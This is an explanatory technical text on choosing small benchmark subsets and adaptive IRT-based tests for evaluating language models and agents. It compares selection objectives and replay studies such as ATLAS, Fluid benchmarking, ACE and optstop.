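Fixed test sets work because outcomes are correlated. If scores on different benchmarks were independent, a few of them would give no information about the rest. Correlation also doesn't rule out a theoretical guarantee, because sets chosen in advance need only ordinary submodularity, and some objectives are submodular under any pattern of correlation.

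Smola compared seven selection methods in a replay experiment on 11 tables of recorded scores. The tables include scores from MMLU, the text-embedding tasks, the 114 pooled benchmarks described earlier, and BenchPress, the collection missing two thirds of its scores.

### Predicting the scores of held-out models

Smola randomly divided the models in each table into ten groups, used nine to estimate the correlations and select the benchmarks, and held out the tenth to stand in for new models. Holding out each group once in each of five random divisions gave 50 splits per table.

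Linear regression predicts a held-out model's other scores from its scores on the selected benchmarks alone, using coefficients computed from the estimated correlations. If a model scores two standard deviations above average in college chemistry, and that test correlates at 0.9 with high-school chemistry, the predicted high-school score is 1.8 standard deviations above average. This is the best linear prediction even when scores aren't Gaussian, as is the case on MMLU.

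The measure of success is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average),

where the average is that of the earlier models on each benchmark. Perfect predictions give 1, predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

### Four objectives and a toy suite

Explained variance is the sum, over all N benchmarks, of the share of each one's variance that a regression on the selected benchmarks explains. A selected benchmark's share is 1. If the estimated correlations were exact, selecting k benchmarks would give an R² of (explained variance − k)/(N − k), so the set with the most explained variance would also predict best.

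Facility location, as in the earlier chemistry example, counts only the correlation between each benchmark and its best single substitute in the selected set, and it treats negative correlations as zero. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applied this objective to benchmark scores, and Smola adopted that version.

The other two objectives come from work on sensor placement. Entropy measures the joint uncertainty of the selected scores, so the greedy rule adds the benchmark whose score is hardest to predict from those already selected. Mutual information measures how much knowing the selected scores reduces uncertainty about the unselected ones. Its greedy rule favors a benchmark whose score is hard to predict from the selected benchmarks but easy to predict from the other unselected ones.

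Smola shows the difference with a small suite: three near-duplicate chemistry tests, two tests (here called history and law) that correlate weakly with them, a slightly noisy average of history and law, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. As an invented example, if the chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.2 with history and law, which are uncorrelated with each other, then the average correlates at about 0.70 with both history and law and at 0.28 with chemistry.

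Facility location and explained variance both select a chemistry test first. All seven tests score equally on entropy at the first step, and Smola breaks such ties by explained variance, so entropy selection also starts with chemistry. The table below shows the scores of the candidates for second place. Its entropy column gives the share of variance that the first test leaves unexplained.

| Candidate | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy |
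|---|---|---|---|
| Average of history and law | 1.72 | 1.82 | 0.92 |
| History | 1.22 | 1.39 | 0.96 |
| Outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second chemistry test | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The first two objectives pick the average, which is a proxy for both history and law, while entropy picks the outlier, which isn't a proxy for any other test. The pair of tests chosen by the first two objectives explains 56% of the variance in the five remaining tests, compared with 39% for the pair chosen by entropy.

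Selection by mutual information starts with the average because the other tests jointly explain 98% of its variance, compared with 93% for a chemistry test. It then picks two of the three chemistry tests. The second of these adds little, but the remaining chemistry test predicts it well.

### Results on recorded scores

The table gives the mean R² with five selected benchmarks for six of the 11 tables. The Open LLM Leaderboard is a public ranking of openly released models, and Epoch AI is a research group that collects benchmark results.

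| Scores | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.680 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| 114 pooled benchmarks | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| Epoch AI | 0.475 | 0.458 | 0.183 | 0.426 | 0.306 |
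| BenchPress | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Smola tested sets of three, five and ten benchmarks, which gave 32 comparisons for each pair of methods. Facility location significantly outperformed mutual information in 15 comparisons, entropy in 15 and random choice in 16, and it was never significantly worse than any of the three. Explained variance significantly outperformed facility location in six comparisons, but by at most 0.005. Some of the 11 tables share models or benchmarks, so their results are not all independent.

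Careful selection matters most when the evaluator can run very few benchmarks. With one text-embedding task selected, facility location reached 0.659 and random choice reached 0.502. With five tasks, the gap was no longer significant. On MMLU, five random subjects reached 0.890, because nearly any five capture the few dimensions along which models differ.

The toy suite's problem also appears in the real scores from the pooled benchmarks. Selection by mutual information usually picked the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, first. By the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks jointly explain 95% of that score's variance, but the score alone predicted the others with an R² of only 0.170. Selection by explained variance usually picked MMLU's astronomy questions first, which alone predicted the others with an R² of 0.533.

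### A guarantee does not make an objective right

Tests chosen by explained variance, which is not submodular, predicted about as well as tests chosen by facility location, which is. Entropy and mutual information are also submodular, but tests chosen by them predicted worse. On the four tables that Smola examined most closely, 10% to 14% of the gains in explained variance grew after a test was picked, which violates diminishing returns.

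These violations did little harm to greedy selection. The guarantee for explained variance depends on the data, and for sets of two it averaged between 51% and 60% of the best value. Smola then searched all sets of three and found that greedy selection reached at least 97.7% of the best explained variance on average. For facility location, the average was at least 98.8%, compared with the 63% in the theorem.

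Adding a benchmark can lower the mutual information objective, so the usual theorem does not cover it. A randomized greedy rule is guaranteed to reach at least 1/e, or 37%, of the best value on average. When Smola ran that rule, it found sets with less mutual information than ordinary greedy selection did, and predictions from those sets were no better. On MMLU they were slightly worse, at 0.902 against 0.906.

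Entropy and mutual information are poorly matched to squared error because they depend on the factor by which variance shrinks, while squared error depends on how much variance remains unexplained. Under these two objectives, halving a tiny uncertainty counts as much as halving a large one. Smola also checked how well each objective ranked random sets of five MMLU subjects by their actual R². The rank correlation was 0.97 for explained variance, 0.81 for facility location, 0.56 for entropy and 0.29 for mutual information.

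An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information for small budgets because it outperformed entropy there. Its advantage came from the tie at entropy's first step, which rounding errors broke arbitrarily. The same problem appears in the replay by Yao and colleagues, where, with one MMLU subject, entropy reached only about 0.61 and facility location reached about 0.86. When explained variance is used to break ties, both methods reach 0.86.

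*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) used a greedy rule with no guarantee and checked how much the result depended on the first pick. The rule multiplies the spread of a benchmark's scores by the share of its variance that the selected benchmarks leave unexplained. Four greedily chosen benchmarks captured 78.5% of the total utility, compared with about 70% when the selection started from a benchmark that the rule had not selected. The greedy selection therefore did well by its own measure. But the rule, like entropy, favours benchmarks that the others predict badly, and high utility does not show that the selected benchmarks predict the rest.

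### When the estimated correlations are wrong

The guarantees for these objectives apply to the estimated correlations, not to the scores of new models. For explained variance, Smola compared the R² implied by the estimated correlations with the R² that five selected benchmarks achieved.

| Scores | Implied R² | Actual R² | Loss due to missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.921 | 0.920 | less than 0.001 |
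| Text-embedding tasks | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.011 |
| 114 pooled benchmarks | 0.709 | 0.593 | 0.103 |
| BenchPress | 0.756 | −0.085 | 0.185 |

The last column covers held-out models that have no score on some of the selected benchmarks. These missing scores account for most of the shortfall on the pooled benchmarks, and an evaluator who runs every selected benchmark would avoid them. On BenchPress, most of the shortfall comes from poorly estimated correlations. Greedy selection still reached 99% of the best facility-location value for sets of three there, but that value was computed from the inaccurate correlations.

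No method was significantly better than random choice on BenchPress. The same was true of the pooled benchmarks when Smola estimated their correlations from a tenth of the models instead of nine tenths. Facility location's score fell from 0.614 to 0.137, about the same as random choice. On MMLU, where a tenth of the models is still more than 500 with complete records, its score barely changed.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, report better results from a larger version of BenchPress, with 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 23% of the scores filled in. From five selected benchmarks, their method predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points, or 4.55 points when they allowed only cheap benchmarks. A stricter test on 27 newly released models used only data from before each release, and the median error with five known scores was 4.83 points.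 These figures don't contradict Smola's, because the predictor and data differ and a median isn't affected by the size of the largest errors, which dominate R².

When few models have scores, an evaluator can use the text of the questions instead to judge how similar they are. Yao and colleagues did this for about 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks, using facility location to choose a small subset without looking at any model's answers. They used some models' scores only to tune one setting, then tested the subsets on other models from a group of 18. With 80 prompts, estimates of overall scores were off by 5.0% on average, compared with 8.4% for random prompts. Errors within single areas such as coding or mathematics were larger, at 14.1% and 21.3%, because over- and underestimates partly cancel in an overall score.

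Similarities learned from the models' answers did worse, with an overall error of 14.1%, probably because 12 models per split are too few to learn from. Choosing the hardest prompts did worst, with an error of 69%, because this rule tends to take most of its prompts from one benchmark.

### Newer models and unequal costs

A random split puts old and new models on both sides, which makes prediction easier than it will be in practice. Smola therefore also selected benchmarks using older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. On HELM Lite, a suite of language benchmarks, selecting with 30 older models and predicting 61 newer ones gave an R² of 0.718 for facility location, 0.581 for explained variance, 0.509 for mutual information and 0.382 for random choice.

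Part of that accuracy reflects only that newer models score higher across the board. When R² is measured against the newer models' own average, facility location's value on HELM Lite drops to 0.371. That was still the highest value there, but five benchmarks were much worse at telling the new models apart than the first figure suggests. On the Epoch AI data, with a cutoff in January 2025, no method had a positive R² by this stricter measure. The ranking of the two best objectives on that data also changed between cutoffs.

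A fixed set also predicts new kinds of test poorly. When Smola left out one type of text-embedding task during selection, the selected benchmarks predicted it no better than randomly chosen ones. Including that type among the benchmarks to predict improved the predictions significantly, even though the rule still could not select any of its tasks. An evaluator who adds a new kind of benchmark should therefore run it on some existing models and then repeat the selection.

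The number of questions in each subject also affects the choice. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, so a budget of 1% of all questions, about 140, covers just one small subject. Taking the first subject in the ordinary greedy order that fit the budget gave an R² of 0.373, worse than the 0.707 from random choice. Smola's rule for tests of different sizes adds the subject with the largest gain per question among those that fit, then keeps either the resulting set or the best single subject that fits, whichever is better. It reached an R² of 0.836. For facility location, this rule guarantees at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the best possible value.

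Choosing the subjects with the fewest questions first did nearly as well on MMLU, and slightly better at budgets between 2% and 5%. That advantage would shrink if each benchmark also had a fixed set-up cost. The number of questions can also be a poor measure of cost. On HELM Lite, its rank correlation with the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, was only 0.14.

### Choosing examples to compare prompts

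*Select Smarter, Not More* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies facility location to automatic prompt optimization, in which a program repeatedly rewrites the instructions for a language model, scores each version on some example tasks and keeps the best. Scoring every version on all 200 or so examples would cost too much, so the paper's method, POES, chooses 20 to use in each round. The examples test different prompts on the same model.

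For a set S of examples, POES maximizes

Σ u(i) + λ × Σ max s(i, j),

where the first sum runs over the examples i in S. The second runs over all available examples j and takes each one's highest similarity to an example in S. The utility u(i) measures how differently the two leading prompts should perform on example i, according to an IRT model in which prompts have abilities and examples have difficulties. It is highest for examples of middling difficulty, which one prompt is likely to pass and the other to fail. The weight λ sets the importance of coverage, without which the rule might choose only questions about dates because the two prompts happen to differ there.

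Ma and colleagues prove that this objective is monotone and submodular if the utilities, the similarities and λ are non-negative. The first sum is additive and the second is facility location, so greedy selection from scratch gets the 63% guarantee. The proof treats the utilities as fixed within a round. They change between rounds as results come in, and an example can become more valuable when a better prompt appears, so this is ordinary submodularity applied in each round, not adaptive submodularity.

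The 63% guarantee doesn't quite cover the method as run either. The method uses random examples for the first two or three rounds, until the IRT estimates become informative. After that it makes only a few swaps per round, each of which must raise the objective by a preset amount. In the published procedure, greedy selection starts from scratch only when there is no previous set, which is never the case after the random rounds. A separate result covers the swaps, but it only carries over the previous set's fraction of the best value, and a random set isn't guaranteed to reach 63%. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the theory bounds the quality of the final prompt.

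On 36 reasoning, language and mathematics tasks, the final prompts from POES had an average accuracy of 88.2%, about six points above the best of five simpler methods. POES ranked first on 14 tasks, and its average rank was 2.56, compared with 3.08 for a random set of examples. It also had the highest mean in all six combinations of two language models and three prompt optimizers. It used about 4% more tokens.

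However, the random baseline kept the same 20 examples throughout, so part of the gain over it may come from changing the examples. Results also varied between runs. On the same four tasks with the same 20-example budget, POES averaged 95.5% in one batch of experiments and 87.5% in another.

Ma and colleagues attribute only 0.8 points of the improvement to facility location, the coverage term in POES, but their accuracies for five tasks suggest a larger role. Removing that term alone lowered average accuracy from 88.5% to 82.2%. Removing the random early rounds lowered it to 83.0%. The largest drop, to 75.7%, came from fixing the settings that POES normally adjusts as it runs, and the 63% guarantee does not cover those adjustments.

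## Replay experiments on tests that adapt to each model

A fixed test gives every model the same questions, so some are too easy for strong models and others are too hard for weak ones. An adaptive test avoids this by moving to harder questions after a pass and easier ones after a failure. Most adaptive tests for language models choose questions using item response theory (IRT), and researchers have replayed several of these tests on recorded results.

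### How an adaptive test with IRT works

The two-parameter version of IRT gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and gives each AI model a single ability θ. The model passes the item with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes the item half the time. The higher the item's discrimination, the more steeply the pass probability rises with ability around that point.

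1. Fit a and b for every item to the results of earlier models. This step is called calibration.
2. Give the new model an average ability, usually θ = 0, as a first estimate.
3. At the current estimate, compute each unused item's Fisher information, a² × P(1 − P), which measures how precisely its outcome would locate the ability.
4. Run the item with the most information.
5. Update the estimate. For each possible ability, multiply its prior probability by the probabilities of all the results so far, then take the ability with the largest product, or an average weighted by the products.
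6. Stop when the budget runs out or when the standard error, 1/√(total information), falls below a set threshold.

The multiplication in step 5 assumes conditional independence given ability. The most informative item depends on the current estimate, as three invented items show.

| Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
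| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

If every item has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty that matches the model's ability, 12 items bring the standard error below 0.3. With a discrimination of 1, it takes 45.

### Why the theorem does not cover this rule

The rule is greedy, but an item's expected information can rise as results come in, which violates adaptive submodularity. Suppose a model's ability is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The last item in the table then has an expected information of 0.54, the average of 0.07 and 1. If the model passes a different item and this raises the probability of the higher ability to 0.9, the last item's expected information rises to 0.91. This happens even though the outcomes are independent given ability.

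A failure on the other item would have lowered the expected information to 0.16, which leaves the average over both results at 0.54. Counting passes breaks the condition in the same way. In practice, evaluators compute information at a single estimated ability, which makes the jump larger. The item's information rises from 0.07 to 1 as the estimate moves from 0 to 2.

The rule has a different justification. When the ability is known, each item's information is a fixed number, and the information from conditionally independent items adds up. The best set of k items is then the k most informative ones, which greedy selection finds. In practice, evaluators don't know the ability, but as their estimate settles, their choices approach the ones they would make if they did. This argument doesn't bound the loss from the first few items, when the estimate may be far off.

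An evaluator who wants a guarantee could instead pick the item with the largest information gain about the model's ability and rely on the separate theorem for that rule.

### Fewer items on a single benchmark

ATLAS, the adaptive test that Li and colleagues built, adds a third parameter to each item for the chance that a weak model passes it. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on one type. Each test has between 30 and 500 items. The table compares ATLAS, at a standard-error threshold of 0.1, with 100 random items. The ability error is the average distance from the ability estimate based on all the items, on a scale from about −3 to 3. The score error is in percentage points of accuracy.

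| Benchmark | Items in ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, random | Score error, ATLAS | Score error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

ATLAS ran less than 1% of HellaSwag's 5,600 items. On the ability scale, it clearly beat random selection on two of the three benchmarks. Its score errors were about the same as random selection's, so for an evaluator who wants the usual accuracy score, the benefit is a shorter test.

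On WinoGrande, even that benefit is doubtful. The share of correct answers on 70 random items would miss the true score by at most about 4.8 points on average, which is also ATLAS's error. Shortening the adaptive test from 70 items to 32 raised its error only to 5.0 points, so most of the error probably comes from the statistical model rather than the test's length.

The standard error used by the stopping rule also seems too small. If it really were 0.1, the average error in estimated ability would be about 0.08, but on HellaSwag and WinoGrande it was nearly twice that. Residual correlation between items or errors in the item parameters could cause this. Li and colleagues also used different estimation methods for the short tests and the full item bank.

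Fixed sets sometimes did as well as adaptive tests but used more items. TinyBenchmarks, a published fixed set, had a score error of 1.9 points on HellaSwag with 97 items. MetaBench had an ability error of 0.152 on WinoGrande with 133 items, but its two fixed sets for HellaSwag did far worse than random selection.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the effect of scoring from that of selection. They ran their adaptive test on six language models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training, using six benchmarks with items calibrated on 102 other models. The table gives their results for 100 items per benchmark.

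| Method | Rank distance | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

The rank distance measures how well a model's result on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that tests the same capability. Fluctuation is the total movement of the score between successive checkpoints divided by the score's net change over training, so it is about 1 when the score rises steadily.

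IRT scoring, which an evaluator can use with any set of items, accounts for most of the improvement in predicting ranks, while adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation. The comparison with MetaBench, a fixed set of about 143 items per benchmark, supports this. MetaBench predicted ranks almost as well as an adaptive test of equal length, with a distance of 8.7 against 8.6, but its scores fluctuated three times as much.

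The adaptive test also selected fewer mislabelled questions. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 questions that an earlier audit had found to be mislabelled, compared with 0.01 in adaptively chosen sets of 100. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination and therefore provide little information.

Hofmann and colleagues also let test length vary, stopping once the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

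### Ranking models on graded answers

Summaries and translations usually get a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to such scores by treating each one as normally distributed, with the IRT pass probability P as its mean and kP(1 − P) as its variance. The constant k measures how noisy the scores are. The paper drops a small term from the information, which leaves P(1 − P)/k, the earlier formula with 1/k in place of a².

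Their method ranks several models at once. It keeps testing until it can order every pair of neighbours in the ranking with 95% confidence, or until the budget runs out. If a pair is still unclear, it gives the next item to the model whose result is expected to reduce uncertainty more per dollar, which is often the cheaper one.

The replay covered five tasks and 21 models, with four models at a time treated as new. Using 2% of the items, the adaptive method produced rankings with an average Kendall's tau of 0.75 against the full results, compared with about 0.62 for random selection of the same number of items. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Four models form six pairs, so on average the adaptive method ordered about 5.2 pairs correctly and random selection about 4.9. When the adaptive method reported confidence in an order, that order was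 correct 99% of the time. Adaptive tests that stopped early used 32% fewer items than adaptive tests of a fixed length.

These figures exclude the cost of calibration, which requires earlier models to answer every item. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the method's savings on a dataset cover that cost after about 70 model evaluations. A team that plans to test a dozen models on a new benchmark would therefore spend more than it saves, unless others have already published the calibration results it needs.

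### Predicting scores on other benchmarks

A single ability is too crude to predict results on many different tasks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues therefore use one general ability and three narrower ones in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In the replay, the evaluator ran a model on a few items from some tasks and predicted its scores on 112 other tasks.

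When a test measures several abilities, each item's information is a matrix. These matrices still sum across items, but a prediction's uncertainty depends on the inverse of the sum, so greedy selection is not necessarily optimal even when the abilities are known. Krumdick and colleagues pick the item that most reduces the total uncertainty of the predictions.

The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128. Part of this error is unavoidable because each task's true score came from only 128 held-out items. Chance variation in those scores could account for up to about 3.5 points.

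Counting items can be misleading here, since an item from one reasoning task costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions. Random selection needed almost 400,000 tokens to reach a 7-point error. Krumdick and colleagues reduced this to 141,000 by choosing items for their expected gain, and to 22,000 by dividing each item's expected gain by its expected number of tokens. Simply running the items that used the fewest tokens did not work well.

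Adapting the test to each model improved on the best set chosen in advance at all but the largest budgets, but the simpler selection methods were no better than random selection once the test had about 64 items. For sets chosen in advance, ordinary regression on the observed answers was the most accurate method at 1,024 items.

### Models stronger than the calibration models

An evaluator who uses these methods on a new frontier model relies on item parameters from weaker models. The replays hardly test this case.

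| Study | Models used for calibration | Models used as new |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 90% of the models on each benchmark | the other 10%, with a similar range of abilities |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 102 finished models | six models, from early training onwards |
| Balkır and colleagues | 17 | 4, chosen at random |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 55 | 10, chosen at random |

In the closest test, Li and colleagues used ARC and 322 models released after those used for calibration. The ability error was larger, as reported earlier, and the score error rose from about 3.2 to 4.4 points. These models were newer but not necessarily stronger. Li and colleagues give no error for random selection on the same models, so we can't tell whether adaptive selection kept its advantage over random selection.

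Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no calibration model passed all get the same maximum difficulty, which is a problem when testing a stronger model. The adaptive test soon reaches these items, and the evaluator cannot tell from the old results which of them are harder. If there are 200 such items and the new model can pass half of them, the evaluator has no good basis for choosing the next one. The method therefore loses its advantage on the part of the benchmark that matters most for this model. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with new results.

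Ling and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the wider literature on methods that rely on earlier models' answers. When a new model is much better than the old ones, the advantage of these methods may shrink until random sampling is competitive.

Krumdick and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from their main analysis. A preliminary check suggested that the results also hold for these models.

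### Choosing tasks for AI agents

Agents are the most expensive AI systems to test. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks, using published results for 12 to 101 agents on each. None of the 14 uses the tested agent's own results, so each chooses a fixed set of tasks. An adaptive test for agents would have to beat these baselines.

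The table gives median results for four benchmarks when the evaluator ran a fifth of the tasks. USACO is a set of programming contest problems, and Online-Mind2Web tests web browsing. Category partition spreads the budget over different types and lengths of task. The last column shows results for the tasks that a separate AI model judged hardest from their descriptions.

| Benchmark | Tasks run | Score error, random | Score error, category partition | Failures, random | Failures, judged hardest |
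|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 27 | 53 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 122 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 89 | 109 |
| USACO | 62 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 37 | 53 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 48 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 30 | 44 |

For estimating success rates, category partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks and was significantly better than random selection overall, but it was much worse on USACO. Sets of difficult tasks gave poor estimates. On SWE-bench Verified, estimates from the tasks judged hardest were off by a median of 26 points, because Asgari and colleagues used the success rate on those tasks without adjusting it. IRT avoids this bias by accounting for each item's difficulty.

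Selecting the tasks judged hardest was the best or tied for best way to find failures on six benchmarks, but those tasks also cost more to run. On SWE-bench Verified, they produced 53 failures for $80, while randomly selected tasks produced 27 for $45, so the hardest tasks yielded only about 9% more failures per dollar. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, the tasks judged hardest produced 26 failures for $61 and random tasks produced 19 for $37, so random selection found more failures per dollar. Judging the tasks cost another $6 to $8 per benchmark, but an evaluator can reuse the judgments for other agents.

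Asgari and colleagues also tested a rule, similar to selection by Fisher information, that first runs the tasks that about half of the other agents passed. It found fewer failures than random selection on eight of the ten benchmarks. The typical agent fails more than half of the tasks on those eight, so a task that half of the agents pass is easier than average. The rule found more failures than random selection only on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, where agents usually succeed. Tasks that are good for measuring ability are therefore not necessarily good for finding failures.

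An adaptive search could look for similar tasks after each failure, as in the earlier example with families of near-duplicates, but the study doesn't show how much this would help.

### Active learning over generated capabilities

Where no benchmark or earlier results exist, an AI model can write the test. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) presents ACE, a method in which OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into 78 capabilities and wrote about 109 tasks for each. ACE places the capabilities on a two-dimensional map by how similar their descriptions are. It then predicts the scores on untested capabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby points have similar values. Each probe in ACE is a whole capability with all its tasks.

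Afkanpour and colleagues replayed two selection rules on the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini. One rule selects the capability with the most uncertain score, and the other selects the capability whose test would most reduce the average uncertainty over the remaining ones. The two rules reduced prediction error at a similar rate, but the second reduced the stated uncertainty faster. The experiment compares the rules only with each other, so it does not show that either beats random selection.

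Like the Gaussian models described earlier, ACE adapts to results only when new scores change the fitted parameters. It doesn't depend on earlier models' results, so a stronger model would not make its calibration outdated. However, the generated tasks may become too easy, and many tasks within a capability were similar.

### Stopping early without choosing items

An evaluator can also run fewer tests by taking items in random order and stopping when the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. It stops when the 97% credible interval for the average score is narrower than 5 percentage points, or when further tests barely narrow it. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the statistical model is right.

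Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. All the planned trials ran, while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials, with an average of 81%. Stopping early would have changed the score by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

The savings look large partly because the original plan ran each item ten times. Running each item once would already have removed 90% of the trials, and Pilditch notes that plans with fewer trials leave less to save. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of the pass/fail version, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

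Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a long run of failures can make a weak estimate look precise. If the estimated pass rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. None of the nine settings had a pass rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

The tool needs no calibration, so it suits new benchmarks and models stronger than any before. But it assumes the order of the items carries no information, and Pilditch warns that adaptive item selection may violate this assumption. An evaluator who chooses harder items after each pass can get a narrow interval around a pass rate far below the benchmark average. Adaptive tests therefore need a stopping rule that accounts for the difficulty of the chosen items, such as one based on the IRT standard error.

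### What a replay cannot show

A replay contains only the correlations present in the recorded models. Suppose a bank has ten hard items built from one template, and earlier models passed or failed each of them independently given their ability. A new model has learned the template and passes all ten. If each item has an information of 1, the evaluator computes a standard error of 0.32, but the ten results together carry only as much information as one, so the true standard error is about 1. No replay on the earlier models could have revealed this. To detect it, the evaluator would have to test the new model on extra items chosen at random from outside the template and check whether the estimated ability predicts the results.

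On the ability scale, Li and colleagues compare the short test's estimate with one from the full bank, and both estimates come from the same IRT model. If that model misrepresents a new system, both estimates can be wrong in the same way and still agree. Comparisons with the plain full-benchmark score, or with results on a different benchmark, are less exposed to this problem.

These replays also don't measure how far the adaptive rule is from the best possible policy, because they compare it with random selection, fixed sets and other simple rules. A computer can find the best policy for ten pass/fail items, as in the X-ray experiment described earlier, but not for the 5,600 items of HellaSwag. The upper bound computed during a run doesn't help either, because gains in Fisher information can rise as testing continues.
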